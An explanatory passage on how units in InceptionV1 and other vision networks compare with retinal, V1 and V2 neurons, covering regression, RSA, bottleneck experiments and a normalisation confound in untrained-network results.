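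| Cells | What they respond to | Closest family in InceptionV1 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre-surround (retina, LGN) | A light spot in a dark ring, or the reverse | Colour centre-surround, conv2d2 | The units compare colours and come after the edge detectors |
| Simple (V1) | An edge at one orientation and position | Gabor filters, conv2d0 | The units take in pixels, not centre-surround signals |
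| Complex (V1) | An edge at one orientation, with tolerance for shifts | Complex Gabor, conv2d1 | The units' responses vary more with position than the standard model of complex cells allows |
| V2 neurons | Angles, textures, and which side of a border belongs to an object | Corners and textures, conv2d2; boundaries, mixed3b | Researchers have not agreed on a model of V2 |

The neurons in the table are less well understood than its labels imply. According to *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*, many V1 neurons are neither simple nor complex cells, and the classical models often fail to predict how these neurons respond to naturalistic images. Bowren, Sanchez-Giraldo and Schwartz (2021) write in *Inference via Sparse Coding in a Hierarchical Vision Model* that the receptive fields of V2 neurons are not fully understood.

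### What each kind of comparison can establish

The simplest comparison is between tuning curves. If a unit and a neuron both respond to edges within 20 degrees of vertical, they have similar orientation tuning, but they may still differ in any property the experimenter didn't vary. For example, an experimenter would have to show the neurons and the units the same two-sided textures and controls to establish that the feature Konz and colleagues mention in mouse cortex matches the high-low frequency detectors.

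A second approach is to predict a neuron's recorded responses from a weighted sum of a layer's units. The experimenter fits the weights on some images and tests the prediction on others. Because a neuron's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next, a fair score counts only the variation that the images cause. Suppose a neuron's responses have a variance of 10, of which 6 is noise between repeats. A model with a mean squared error of 8 explains 2 of the remaining 4, or 50 per cent of the explainable variance. A high score shows that the layer contains the information needed to predict the neuron's responses, but not that any single unit resembles the neuron, since the prediction may combine dozens of units.

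Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether images that produce similar responses in the network also produce similar responses in the brain. For every pair of images, the experimenter calculates how different the two response patterns are, usually as 1 minus their correlation across units. This gives one table of distances for the network and another for the brain, and the score is the rank correlation between the tables. RSA needs no fitted weights, but like CKA, it describes a whole layer and can't identify a family of units within it.

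### A narrow layer produces centre-surround filters

InceptionV1 has no retina-like first stage, since its first filters already detect oriented edges. *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex* (Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the optic nerve explains the difference. The nerve has a limited number of fibres, so the retina must encode the whole scene with relatively few output cells.

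They trained small networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. Two convolutional layers represented the retina. The first had 32 channels, and the second had 32, 4, 2 or 1. Up to four more 32-channel convolutional layers represented the brain, followed by two fully connected layers. Every filter was 9×9 pixels, large enough to show its shape clearly. They trained ten copies of each design. To map a unit's receptive field, they calculated how a small change to each pixel of a blank image would change the unit's response. This is mathematically equivalent to a common physiological method that uses faint random noise.

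When the retina's output layer had 32 channels, it had mostly oriented receptive fields and no centre-surround ones. When it had 4, 2 or 1 channels, it had centre-surround receptive fields, and the next layer had mostly oriented ones. This result held whatever the depth of the brain network, except when that network had no convolutional layers, in which case the shapes of the receptive fields varied from run to run.

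When Lindsey and colleagues put two narrow layers in a row, to represent the retina and the LGN, both developed centre-surround receptive fields, and oriented ones appeared in the next layer. They also built a version in which units at different positions did not share weights. This version limited the number of neurons but not the number of types of neuron. Centre-surround receptive fields still formed, and they fell into two groups, one excited by light in the centre and the other by dark. The number of neurons therefore seems to matter more than the number of types.

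The oriented units received input from centre-surround units lined up along the preferred edge, as Hubel and Wiesel had proposed for V1. Most units in the first brain layer behaved like simple cells, and most in the second like complex cells. The researchers tested this by optimising an image for each unit from several random starts. The resulting image should be the same each time for a simple cell but vary for a complex cell, which has several preferred images. InceptionV1 has a similar order.

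The theory also fits InceptionV1's lack of a retina-like stage. A colour image of 224×224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and conv2d0 turns them into 802,816 responses, more than five times as many. Max pooling reduces these to 200,704, which is still more than the input. The layer therefore lacks the kind of bottleneck that produced centre-surround filters.

The experiment shows that a bottleneck is enough to produce this arrangement in a small classifier, but not that the optic nerve caused it in evolution. Other theories derive centre-surround receptive fields from noise and the energy neurons use to fire, without any classification task. When Lindsey and colleagues added noise and a penalty on activity to their network without a bottleneck, its receptive fields stayed oriented. This is weak evidence against those theories, because the setup differed in many ways from the earlier theoretical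 work. Their model retina also received no colour or motion, and its bottleneck versions had at most four channels, compared with 20 to 30 types of ganglion cell in a real retina.

The retina's responses depended on the depth of the brain network. When the retina had one output channel and the brain network was deep, a linear model explained about 90 per cent of the variation in the retina's responses. With a shallower brain network, the responses were less linear and made the object classes easier to separate. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that animals with smaller visual brains may likewise do more feature detection in the eye. In mice, the most common type of ganglion cell seems to detect predators overhead, whereas the most common type in primates responds almost linearly. But both kinds of cell occur in species of all sizes, so this comparison is only suggestive.

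### Predicting V1 responses in monkeys

Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, asked which layer of a trained classifier best predicts V1. They showed two awake macaques 1,450 greyscale photographs and four synthetic textures based on each one, for 60 milliseconds per image. They recorded 262 neurons and kept the 166 for which the image accounted for at least 15 per cent of the variance in the responses. They then fed the same images to VGG-19 and predicted each neuron's firing rate as

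r(x) = exp(wᵀΦ(x) + b)

Φ(x) is the list of one layer's responses to image x, w contains the fitted weights, b is a constant, and the exponential keeps the rate positive. The fifth of the 16 convolutional layers, conv3_1, gave the best predictions, explaining 51.6 per cent of the explainable variance. Scores rose steadily from 31 per cent in the first layer to this peak, then fell in the later layers.

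The best layer depends partly on the size of the input images. Shrinking an image makes each unit cover more of the scene, so an earlier layer can match the size of V1 receptive fields. Cadena and colleagues repeated the test with the images rescaled by 0.67 and 1.5. The best layer shifted, but conv3_1 at the original scale remained the best combination of layer and scale, and the earlier layer conv2_2 did only slightly worse on the smaller images. The result is therefore stronger evidence that V1 matches an early-to-middle stage of VGG-19 than that it matches one particular layer.

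At the original scale, VGG-19's conv3_1 units had receptive fields of about 0.68 degrees of visual angle, or 24 pixels. In InceptionV1, that size falls between the receptive field sizes of conv2d2 and the narrowest branch of mixed3a. This makes conv2d2 a reasonable place to start looking for V1-like responses, but VGG-19's scores may not apply to InceptionV1, which has different filters.

A layer's score can also depend heavily on the fitting procedure. Predicting one neuron from conv3_1 meant fitting 25,600 weights (10×10 positions in 256 channels) from about 7,250 images. Cadena and colleagues used penalties that favoured few channels and compact, smooth patterns of weights. Without these penalties, the score fell from 52 to 33 per cent, almost as low as the first layer's.

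Even with the penalties, each prediction combined many units. On average, 20 of the 256 channels held 82 per cent of the squared weight. For a catalogue, it would be more useful to predict each neuron from its single best unit at one position and report how much the score drops. A small drop would be evidence that a neuron and a unit have similar tuning, at least for greyscale images.

### Whether V1 is a bank of Gabor filters

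Cadena and colleagues found that conv3_1 predicted V1 better than classical models based on a single linear filter or on wavelets (small oriented waves similar to Gabors). They argue that researchers should revise the view of V1 as a bank of Gabor filters, because the best models needed at least four nonlinear steps. VGG-19's first layer scored low, but its 3×3 filters are too small to be recognisable Gabors, so its score is not separate evidence for revising that view.

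A convolutional network trained directly on the recorded neurons predicted them about as well as VGG-19 did, though VGG-19's pretrained features reached this level with only 20 per cent of the data. Learning to recognise objects therefore produces features useful for describing V1, but other kinds of training can produce them too.

Researchers use compact models to test how much of this complexity is necessary. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* presents two-layer models of mouse and monkey V1. For the mouse data, the experimenters recorded 29,608 neurons in six animals, showed the animals between 32,440 and 52,868 images, and analysed the 14,504 neurons that responded reliably. The paper's prediction model has a readout with separate weights for horizontal position, vertical position and channel. For a layer the size of conv3_1, such a readout would need 276 weights per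 neuron instead of 25,600. Cadena and colleagues tried a readout on VGG-19 that similarly separated position from channel, but it explained only 45.5 per cent of the explainable variance, presumably because the network's features had not been trained to suit it.

A two-layer network could model V1 neurons well even if VGG-19 needs at least four nonlinear steps to do so. VGG-19 needs several layers of small filters just to cover a V1 neuron's receptive field, while a network designed for V1 can use large filters in its first layer. The number of layers is therefore a poor measure of how complicated a neuron's computation is.

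The mouse neurons had Gabor-like linear receptive fields, which is also compatible with the failure of simple Gabor models. A neuron's linear receptive field is the single filter that best approximates it. This filter can look like a Gabor even when the neuron responds to photographs in ways the filter does not predict, just as conv2d1 units can combine several Gabors.

### Texture sensitivity in V2

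Researchers can test the texture and shape units of later layers in the same way as V2 neurons. Freeman and colleagues reported in 2013 that V2 is sensitive to the structure of natural textures. The usual test compares responses to a texture with responses to noise that has the same spatial frequencies and orientations but lacks the texture's other regularities. The index is (T − N) / (T + N), where T and N are the average responses to texture and noise.

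This test separates the first layer of a network from later ones particularly well. The squared output of a linear filter, averaged over all positions, depends only on the image's power at each frequency and orientation. If the texture and noise match exactly in power, a conv2d0 unit must have an index of zero when the index is computed from its average squared output before the ReLU. A clearly positive index in conv2d2 or mixed3a would show that the network had combined filter responses to detect something more than frequency and orientation.

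Bowren and colleagues applied a texture-sensitivity measure to a V2 model trained on unlabeled photographs. The model's first stage contained fixed Gabor filters at 12 orientations and three frequencies. Its second stage combined pairs of these filters into complex cells, giving 1,296 responses per image patch. The model reduced these responses to 100 principal components and then learned 800 V2-like units from 400,000 patches, using either sparse coding or ICA.

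With a stronger sparsity penalty, the learned patterns included curves and corners, much like the simple shape units of conv2d2. These shapes can therefore form without class labels, although the model's Gabor filters were built in. Increasing the sparsity also brought the model's texture sensitivity closer to V2's, but this is modest evidence because it is only one measure and the experimenter can adjust the sparsity. The ICA version classified images better but matched V2's texture sensitivity less well.

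Bowren and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Laskar and colleagues as one of several in which trained classifiers captured processing in low- and mid-level visual areas. Relating such findings to the catalogue would require calculating each unit's texture index and checking whether high values occur mainly in the texture family.

### An untrained network that seemed to match V1 better

*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, by the independent researcher Nils Leutenegger, reported that a small untrained network resembled V1 and V2 more than a trained copy did. If training gives a network brain-like features, the trained copy should have been the closer match. Leutenegger used RSA to compare the network's responses with those of three people who had viewed 720 photographs of objects from the THINGS collection. The brain responses came from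 functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. The untrained network scored 0.053 in V1 and 0.029 in V2, while the copy trained by backpropagation, the standard method, scored 0.022 and 0.012.

The network was a poor substitute for InceptionV1. It learned ten classes from only 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, and its 3×3 first-layer filters did not resemble Gabors. Leutenegger also averaged each channel over the whole image before the comparison, which discarded the position of every edge.

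In a follow-up, *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, Leutenegger (2026) changed only the size of the images given to the finished networks. At 32 pixels, the size used in training, the study found no difference between the trained and untrained networks' V1 scores. As the images grew to 224 pixels, the trained network's score fell from 0.046 to 0.023, while the untrained network's rose from 0.045 to 0.053. The untrained network still did no better than a model with no filters that used only each image's average brightness, which scored 0.054.

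In a third study, Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, traced the advantage to how the analysis normalised the brain responses. Some voxels respond more than others to every image, and this common pattern can dominate the correlation between two images. An invented example with three voxels shows how:

| | Image A | Image B | Distance (1 − correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
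| Differences between the images only | (1, −1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| With a common pattern of (0, 4, 8) added | (1, 3, 8) | (−1, 5, 8) | 0.09 |

Adding the same numbers to two opposite patterns makes them look almost identical. The remaining distances between images then depend heavily on how strongly each image follows the common pattern. Regression is unaffected because its constant term accounts for a voxel's average response.

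Leutenegger compared several analyses on THINGS and on 515 images from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) that eight people had each seen three times. The regression used a 4×4 grid of averages from each channel, so it kept some information about position. The table shows the untrained network's V1 score minus the trained network's.

| Analysis | THINGS | NSD |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, unnormalised brain responses | +0.100 | +0.116 |
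| RSA, brain responses normalised within each scanning session | +0.005 | −0.012 |
| RSA, unnormalised brain responses, standardised network units | +0.002 | −0.004 |
| Regression | −0.043 | −0.054 |

The original analysis normalised each voxel over all of a person's sessions. The 720 photographs came from a single session, so some of the common pattern remained and produced the original advantage of about 0.03. Before loading the unnormalised NSD responses, Leutenegger predicted that they would show the advantage too, and they did in all eight people. Removing the effect of overall response strength from both sets of distances changed the NSD difference from +0.116 to −0.009. This is strong evidence that the analysis created most of the advantage.

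The untrained network still led in THINGS under a different distance measure that the common pattern can't affect, and Leutenegger did not find out why. Of the 88 predictions evaluated in the third study, 24 failed. The V2 result was not re-tested, but it came from the same normalisation, so it should not be relied on either.

The controls suggest that, in these data, a high score for a layer would be weak evidence that its units detect edges. In the regression on NSD, two maps of local brightness and contrast scored 0.417 with 32 numbers per image, while the trained network scored 0.395 and the untrained one 0.342 with 512 each. In THINGS, a bank of Gabor filters scored at most 0.021, even though V1 has many orientation-selective neurons. A voxel pools the activity of many neurons with different preferences, which may hide much of their orientation tuning.

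### Common images, common constraints or a weak measure

Different families of units can resemble neurons for different reasons. Shared image statistics are a strong candidate for oriented edges, because sparse coding and ICA find similar filters in photographs without labels or a model of the brain. But they can't be the whole explanation, because the filters in Caron and colleagues' AlexNet are mostly colour-only. For centre-surround receptive fields, Lindsey and colleagues provide better evidence for a shared constraint. They changed the width of one layer while keeping the images and task the same, and the receptive fields changed with it.

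A score for a whole layer is harder to attribute to either cause. Before using such a score as evidence that training made a network more brain-like, researchers should show that the network outscores both an untrained copy and a simple brightness-and-contrast model, with the same image size and normalisation for all three. Cadena and colleagues' single-neuron recordings are a better basis for comparing units than fMRI, which averages over neurons with different tuning.

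A catalogue can still note a unit's biological counterpart where someone has tested the comparison directly. The entry for a complex Gabor unit could show its response to a sliding edge next to a complex cell's response to the same edge. Scores for whole layers don't belong in entries for individual units, because a layer's score doesn't show which units contributed to it.
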